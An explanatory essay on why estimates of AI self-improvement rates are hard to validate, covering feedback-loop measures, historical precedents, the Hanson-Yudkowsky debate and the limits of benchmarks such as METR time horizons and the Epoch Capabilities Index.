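# Why estimates of AI self-improvement rates are hard to validate

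## What is a rate of self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. It was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models to do part of the work on the next ones. People inside and outside those companies had begun to publish estimates of how much this speeds up research, ranging from less than twofold to more than tenfold. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement, but much of it arises because the estimates measure different things under the same name, and all of them are hard to check.

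Researchers also disagree about what "self-improvement" covers. A note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists the competing definitions. Some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into model development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Self-improvement has been under way for years by the loosest definition but has not started by the strictest. The loose definition is more useful for measurement because it lets researchers ask how strong the feedback is instead of whether self-improvement is happening.

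### How a new model gets made

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a better mix of training data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Researchers test these ideas, usually on small models or in short runs, and discard most of them. The rest go into the main training run, which can occupy a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months and produces the model that the company keeps or releases. Staff then evaluate that model on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and use what they learn to develop the next round of ideas. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the daily work as a painstaking process of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, and comparing outputs.

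Training compute is the computation used in the main training run, and experiment compute is the computation used to try out ideas beforehand. Experiments use the larger share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

AI helps most with programming. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code, though no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contribute eight times as much code per day as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. There are signs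 that AI also helps with research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at these decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about where self-improvement leads. He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

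Good's argument establishes that a feedback loop would exist, but not how strong it would be. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some input that the AI cannot supply runs short. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already framed the question in terms of returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

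### Three numbers that pass for one

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this strictly. An uplift of four means that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work from every technical employee in each hour. That speedup has to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding, which is one reason Redwood doubted a reported fourfold figure.

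The acceleration factor is the current pace of capability progress divided by its pace in an earlier baseline period. Unlike labour uplift, which describes people, it describes models. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of this kind. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The causal condition is needed because the ratio alone does not distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by buying more chips.

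Feedback gain is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes by making later research more productive. It is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Each improvement leads to a larger one if the gain is above one, so progress sustains itself, and to a smaller one if the gain is below one.

Published figures for staff productivity and for the rate of model improvement can differ widely. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, and that its models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

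For example, suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on a capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. A typical project takes 100 days, of which people work for 56 and wait for experiments to run for the other 44. AI tools then let people do their part ten times as fast, so labour uplift is ten. Their work now takes fewer than 6 days, but the experiments still take 44, so the project takes about 50 days. Projects finish twice as fast and the models gain 20 points a year, so the acceleration factor is two.

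Neither number is enough to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down. Suppose the laboratory's staff and chips stay fixed. Every 10 points of progress makes research 20% more productive, because the tools are better, but it also makes the next 10 points take 30% more work, because the easy ideas are gone. Each step then multiplies the pace by 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92, so progress slows. The 20% rise in productivity offsets the added difficulty of only about 7 points for every 10 gained, so the feedback gain is about 0.7. If every 10 points made research 40% more productive instead, the feedback gain would be about 1.3 and progress would speed up.

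| Points gained since the tools arrived | Points per year, feedback gain 0.7 | Points per year, feedback gain 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| 30 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| 60 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| 90 | 9.7 | 39.0 |

With the weaker loop, the laboratory is back below its old pace after a little over six years. With the stronger loop, it covers the same 90 points in about three and a half years and is then moving nearly four times as fast as it did before the tools. On the day the tools arrived, both versions of the laboratory would have reported a labour uplift of ten and an acceleration factor of two.

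Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop is amplifying itself. The paper uses a fuller model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing the loop's gain, and self-amplification may take a long time to become visible when the gain is only slightly above one. Burtsev also finds that improvements passing between companies can make the field as a whole self-amplifying even when no single company is, so an estimate made inside one company may miss part of the loop.

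It is also ambiguous whose effort counts. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) applies a demanding test: each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, including work done by machines. Progress can speed up in calendar time and still fail this test. For example, when machines take over people's tasks, each improvement can take less human effort and arrive sooner but require more total computation.

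Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used index of AI capabilities, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent return at about 9%, and even that figure relies on a fourfold productivity gain that they think is exaggerated. They also think the return is rising.

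### Effective compute and the two hypotheses

Index points are an awkward unit because 10 points at the top of a scale may not represent as much progress as 10 at the bottom. Much of the literature therefore uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, so it triples when new methods reach the same capability with a third of the compute. A company that uses four times the training compute with methods three times as efficient has raised its effective compute twelvefold. As a long-run example of efficiency gains, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

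Training compute depends on money, chips and electricity, while algorithmic efficiency comes from research, which is where AI assists. The core of the loop is therefore that better methods produce better models, which help researchers find better methods. Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that an improved method helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing would gain less from better methods.

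We can use these terms to state the fast and slow hypotheses so that evidence could count against them. Both describe what would happen if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed constant. The fast hypothesis predicts that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the one before it, several times in a row, because better models make the research more productive. The slow hypothesis predicts that doubling times shorten while AI tools spread through the laboratory, then hold steady or lengthen again. Since both predict shorter doubling times at first, an acceleration factor of two today is consistent with either.

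The number of doublings that counts as "several times in a row" should be agreed before anyone looks at the data, because a loop can be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. For example, if the low-level code that drives the chips runs at half of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, however good it becomes. Three doublings would be a reasonable minimum, since they would mean eight times the efficiency from the same chips and would be hard to get from a single kind of improvement that soon runs out.

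The fast hypothesis does not require AI to do all of the research. Full automation would not guarantee it either, because automated research could still run into diminishing returns. The hypothesis is also weaker than an intelligence explosion as economists strictly define it, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. It may hold only for some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a self-sustaining speed-up more likely in the near term for work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than for abilities in general. Which hypothesis is right still matters a great deal, because Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

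No company holds its inputs constant. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Anyone testing the hypotheses has to estimate how much such growth contributed and subtract it.

### What it would take to validate an estimate

An estimate of self-improvement needs a measure with known error and a counterfactual. We can find a thermometer's error by comparing its readings with 0 degrees Celsius in melting ice and 100 in boiling water at sea level. Establishing cause is harder, so doctors in a drug trial randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and the placebo group provides the counterfactual by showing what would have happened without the drug. An estimate of self-improvement also needs to agree with estimates from independent methods and predict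 data that wasn't used to fit it.

No model's true ability is known in advance, so a capability index can't be checked the way a thermometer can be checked in melting ice. Staff surveys have more serious problems. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR judged that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The error in using lines of code has a fairly clear direction but an unclear size, so there is no way to correct for it.

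The counterfactual is the pace at which the same company would have progressed over the same months, with the same staff and chips, but without AI help. A comparison with 2024 is a poor substitute because so much else has changed since. Researchers can randomise single tasks, allowing AI on some and forbidding it on others, but even this has become difficult. METR found that software developers declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Researchers cannot realistically randomise whole companies, and a company that gave up AI for a year to serve as a control group would fall behind its competitors.

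Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods would go wrong in different ways, as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one would. Two estimates based on the same benchmark scores share any errors in those scores. Where separate estimates of one quantity exist, they can differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5 times and 10 times for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process, which compound to gains of about 12-fold and 100-fold over two years. Secrecy also makes independent checks harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

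Researchers have come closest to meeting the prediction requirement, at least for the pace of progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted several candidate curves to the history of four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a curve can forecast the next scores well whatever made the earlier ones rise, so accurate forecasts provide little evidence about feedback. To test a feedback gain in the same way, someone would have to publish a value for it, use that value to predict how quickly the next few models should improve with given staff and chips, and then check the prediction once those models exist.

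## Is there a past case to compare with?

When nobody can measure a process directly, a forecaster can use the typical outcome of similar past cases (the reference class) as a first estimate. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, and planners call it reference-class forecasting. It works well for ordinary projects. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping. People who imagine in detail when and where they will shop expect to finish too early, and would do better to ask when they finished last year.

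Choosing the reference class is difficult. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old woman is to die within ten years. She smokes and runs marathons. Fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates, and she belongs to all three groups. The insurer could look only at 50-year-old women who smoke and run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

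The difficulty of choosing which group of cases to base a probability on is called the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every informative account of probability, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional, so that a woman has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs. Neither number then has to be the true one, but Hájek conceded that an insurer still has to decide which to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case such as AI self-improvement.

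### Research that gets harder

The usual evidence for the slow hypothesis comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and find that productivity has been falling sharply. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In the 2017 working paper behind the article, they estimate that the research effort needed to maintain this pace grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which implies that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Depending on whose research spending is counted, the estimated increase ranges from 8-fold to 352-fold.

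"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every case it covers. It fell by a factor of 41 in the US economy as a whole after the 1930s, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms studied. Cotton was an exception, with a slight rise in research productivity if research on crop protection is included. If AI follows this pattern, progress will stay steady only while companies keep putting more into research.

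But Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so research gets "harder" in their sense whenever constant exponential growth takes more people. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls this an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as at the start, so it is not very surprising that the next doubling takes many more researchers than the first.

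We can't tell from falling research productivity whether a self-improvement loop would speed up. That depends on how many times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For AI software, economists call this number the returns to research, or r, and several have tried to estimate it. Suppose the output did the research itself, so that doubling the output also doubled the research done each year. Progress would then speed up if the number were above one and slow down if it were below one.

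We can estimate this roughly from the figures in the working paper if we assume that cumulative effort grew at the same rate as yearly effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives a value of about 5. Even the 352-fold estimate of research effort gives about 2.5. Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year while research on corn seed grew by 7.8% a year, which gives about 0.2. So chips are above the threshold and corn is below it, even though research got harder in both. Chip progress still didn't keep accelerating, because people did the research and they didn't get twice as fast whenever the chips did.

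### Tools that improve tools

Technologies have long been key inputs to making more and better versions of themselves. Smiths used iron to make more and better iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and engineers design chips on computers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, calls this weak recursion. He uses "strong recursion" for a technology that can plan and develop its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

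If weak recursion is the right class, we should expect growth to compound, perhaps quickly, without running away. However, Ball's distinction is about who controls the loop, and a loop controlled by people could still have a feedback gain above one.

The economist Robin Hanson used the history of tools to argue against a sudden takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men argued about this in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968,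 years ahead of almost everyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts from the debate, he argued that the team's inventions didn't speed up its engineering enough to keep the loop going. This explanation is reasonable, but it would fit any failure equally well. Without a way to measure a loop's strength beforehand, we can't tell whether an AI company's loop is closer to Engelbart's or to the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

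Chip design is a closer match because chips help engineers design their successors. *Sustained Strong Recursion* discusses the objection that this already makes Moore's law recursive, and proposes a thought experiment about how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. One commenter argued that recent generations had depended on computers that could simulate the designs better, which may be true but doesn't show that the feedback is strong. The feedback gain depends on how much each further improvement adds, and engineers who can't work without fast computers may still gain little from slightly faster ones. Nobody has run the experiment, and in the historical data, computing power, budgets and the number of engineers all grew together.

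### Growth modes

The history of the world economy is a broader case to compare with. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models two million years of estimated world output as three periods of exponential growth, preceded by the growth of animal brains.

| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
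| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If another growth mode arrives and is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a transition could well come within a century.

The narrow range looks more precise than it is, since it comes from just three ratios. A simpler model that Hanson fitted to the same data gives a next doubling time from under three weeks to four years. He also checked both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The model in the table, which he preferred, then predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, while the simpler one predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson had revised the paper by December 2000, and in the revised abstract he refers to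 a doubling time in days and writes that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

There may not have been separate modes. Holden Karnofsky notes in *A note on historical economic growth* that continuous acceleration could also explain the speed of modern growth. But people who extrapolate continuous acceleration have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a curve on which the human population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

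Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* concludes more modestly that because growth has risen a great deal over history for reasons nobody fully understands, we should give some probability to its rising sharply again. That seems right, but it applies to the whole economy over decades, so we can't use it to estimate the feedback gain inside an AI company this year.

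### Brains and games

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. Natural selection took about as long, or less, to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. He also notes that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, more efficient wiring should have let our ancestors get by with smaller brains. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that if a steady outside pressure could produce steady gains, a mind that used its growing intelligence to improve itself should produce accelerating ones.

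One weakness is that selection for intelligence probably wasn't steady. It would have intensified as hominids came to compete more with their wits, which could have hidden diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that it intensified but thinks this can explain little, because mutations with small benefits usually die out. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population.

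Two other problems are harder to answer. First, much of what sets humans apart comes from culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. AI models already train on that accumulated knowledge, so they can't get the same one-off jump by discovering it. Second, only a species that evolved high intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so the process may look easier to us than it usually is.

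Game-playing programs are a useful comparison because people observed the whole process. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves in the board game Go and improved only by playing against itself, so each stronger version produced better games for training the next. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It matched DeepMind's next best version around day 21 and clearly surpassed it by day 40. As a precedent, this suggests rapid gains with little human help, then slower ones.

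But a computer can apply the rules of go to tell who won a game immediately and with almost no computing, whereas an AI company may need weeks of computing to find out whether an idea works. AlphaGo Zero also got better at go without getting better at designing go programs. DeepMind's researchers had written its learning method, which stayed the same throughout.

Chess programs are an example of people improving the method. Yudkowsky notes that a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. Yet Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. A lead of that size means winning about 95% of the available points. Returns therefore look strongly diminishing if we consider only hardware, even though better software could still bring large gains.

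### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson's best argument is that anyone can invent a mechanism that makes the next case an exception, and that errors build up quickly when we reason in detail about something we have never seen. He therefore wanted to rely on concepts that had already proved useful where data are plentiful. He still expected an economy that doubles in weeks or months, but he doubted that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself.

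Yudkowsky's best argument borrows from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. When policymakers tried to exploit this pattern by accepting more inflation to create jobs, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that a statistical regularity may break once the behaviour that produced it changes. In Yudkowsky's view, Moore's law is such a regularity because it reflects how fast human engineers solved a series of problems. He imagines minds that think a million times faster than people. In about 21 hours, they could do as much thinking as a person living from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing, and it would be strange to assume that their next chip would still take 18 months.

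Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different reference class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the farming and industrial revolutions. One online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

Yudkowsky's case is more convincing as a criticism than as a forecast, because he gives good reason to think that the old curves would break but doesn't show by how much. The million-fold speed-up applies only to thinking, and faster thinking alone wouldn't speed up a chip factory or a training run. He conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson correctly objected that nobody had data on what larger or better-designed minds would achieve.

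Events since 2008 haven't settled the debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men's side predictions about AI before superintelligence and finds that Hanson probably did a little better. That is some evidence about whose judgement to trust, but a person can be right about the early years of AI and wrong about the strength of a self-improvement loop that had barely started. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future are mostly disagreements about how technological change works in general. That describes this debate well, because Yudkowsky and Hanson accepted many of the same historical facts but disagreed about which of them would apply to AI.

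### Can we split the loop into parts?

Yudkowsky proposed that researchers model the underlying causes instead of choosing one historical curve. Each side would say which models the historical facts rule out. A model of chess, for example, would relate a program's strength to its computing power and to the hours programmers had spent on it. Chips, chess and evolution would then be evidence about different parts of one model rather than rival precedents.

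For AI, the parts of the feedback loop might be how much a better model speeds up research, how much that research raises algorithmic efficiency, and how much the added efficiency improves models. We have some past data on each. If we could measure them separately and multiply them, we would know the feedback gain without a precedent for the whole loop.

The best example of this approach working is the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses to explain what a gain above one means. Nobody had made a self-sustaining chain reaction when Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. Fermi nevertheless calculated that the pile would sustain one once it had between 56 and 57 layers. With the 57th layer in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step, until Fermi announced that after the next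 one it would keep rising. The count then doubled every two minutes, with a gain of only 1.0006, until the team shut the reaction down. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected the count to level off again.

Fermi could do this because a neutron behaves much the same in a small test sample as in a large pile, so the quantities he measured separately still held when he combined them. Measurements of the separate parts of the AI loop may not hold in the same way. Take the laboratory from the earlier example, where a project needs 56 days of people's work and 44 days of waiting for experiments. Suppose it has found that making its staff twice as fast shortens the project from 100 days to 72, a 1.39-fold increase in pace, and that new AI tools make its staff ten times as fast. Tenfold is about 3.3 doublings, and multiplying the pace by 1.39 for each doubling raises it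 about threefold, so the laboratory predicts that its pace will triple.

The project's pace only doubles, because the 44 days of waiting remain. Both measurements were correct, but the first came from a time when people's work took up most of the project. The prediction could also have been too low. If the AI tools also halved the waiting by picking better experiments, the project would take about 28 days and the pace would rise 3.6-fold.

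The real track records have the same limitation. They come mostly from years in which research staff and computing power grew together and people made the decisions. They don't cover a period in which AI labour grew tenfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, or one in which AI systems chose most of the experiments. The fast and slow hypotheses differ on how the parts would affect one another under those conditions.

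Even modest errors can matter. If we overestimated or underestimated each of three parts by 25%, we could estimate a true gain of 1 as anywhere from about 0.4 to 2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a similar point, that economic models forecasting explosive growth give opposite results when one key parameter moves from just below one to just above it.

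Fermi could also move a control rod a few inches at a time while he watched the neutron count. AI companies have no equivalent, but they have the only record of these parts working together. That record covers a few years at most, and much of it is benchmark scores.

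## Can the size of a gain be read off a benchmark?

To calculate an acceleration factor from benchmark scores, we need to know how much each new model improves on the last. A given difference in scores must therefore represent the same improvement for weak models as for strong ones, and ordinary benchmarks don't meet that condition for long.

A fixed set of questions can separate models only within a band of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models. The second was much more capable, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, two strong models would both get nearly everything right on a set of easy questions. Varying the difficulty widens the band but makes the results noisier. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty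 can measure a narrow band precisely, while spreading them out leaves only a few at each level.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of subjects from law to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Scores rose by 42.5 points in about three years and by 3.8 in the next two, but the smaller gain is weak evidence that progress slowed, because GPT-4 was already within about 7 points of that limit.

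According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. An acceleration factor compares two periods that together often last longer than that. Researchers therefore use measures that cover a wider range of ability, most commonly time horizons and capability indexes.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are and not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times,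 and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 50% of 4-hour tasks, 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 1 hour.

The curve needs failures as well as successes, because a model's failures on long tasks limit how high its horizon could be. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set, which took people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have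 moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Saturation therefore removes the upper limit on these estimates, rather than bunching them together under a ceiling as it does with MMLU scores.

Near the top of the range, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and raises a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to about 7 hours, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of public optimisation tasks.

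Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. People with the right experience might not take the job. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The human timings are another source of error. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR had only about three successful timings per task, recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for speed. It estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

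Some errors in the task lengths don't affect the estimated growth rate. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. Errors that vary with task length are more serious because they can distort the growth rate, and there is reason to expect them. Because the length estimates are noisy, the tasks rated longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, and the strongest models' horizons depend most on those tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

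### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and that the number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for strong models became more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

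The trend also became steeper, because results fell for older models and rose for newer ones. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

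If an analyst had defined the acceleration factor as the pace since 2024 divided by the average pace since 2019, the old tasks would have given 1.8 and the new ones 2.2. The two trends don't use exactly the same models, but most of the difference comes from the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things. It considers the new set better overall, which is reasonable, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked either trend against a known one.

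A reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* defends the measure by arguing that the wide intervals come mostly from uncertainty about the tasks. Since all the models face the same tasks, differences between them are generally significant even where their intervals overlap. This is a good defence of the ranking, but an acceleration factor also depends on the sizes of the gaps, and it was these sizes that changed when the tasks did.

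### Joining many benchmarks

A capability index covers a wide range of ability by joining easy benchmarks to hard ones. The method comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to analyse how people answer test questions. Its most common formula for AI is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The last symbol, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models just below its difficulty from models just above. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time. If a is 2, the figure is 88%.

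Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question and use the model's score as P. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks used for different models. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

For example, suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a medium one, and a is 1 for both. The old model is one unit above the easy benchmark and two below the medium one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. If a new model scores 73% on the medium benchmark, it is one unit above that benchmark and three units above the old model. This comparison doesn't require testing the new model on the easy benchmark, where it would score about 98%.

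The links are weakest at the top of the scale, as with time horizons. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well on those benchmarks yet. Later results can therefore change the recent part of the trend.

A single number for ability is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models beat the formula's prediction on a programming benchmark and fell short of it on one that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the scores into four abilities, including agentic work and scientific knowledge. If companies shift their effort from one ability to another, a single index can speed up or slow down depending on which benchmarks it contains.

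How large a gain appears also depends on which models it is compared with. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on ECI's existing trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd suspected that the two indexes contained different kinds of task. A reader replied that the outside estimate was just a conversion of Anthropic's figures. If so, results that looked ordinary compared with every company's models looked exceptional compared with Anthropic's earlier ones, which had been behind.

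### Are the steps equal?

ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This choice doesn't affect an acceleration factor, just as the factor by which warming speeds up is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the factor does require equal steps on the scale to be equal steps in ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, calls such a scale an interval scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so we can stretch or squeeze any part of it without changing the order.

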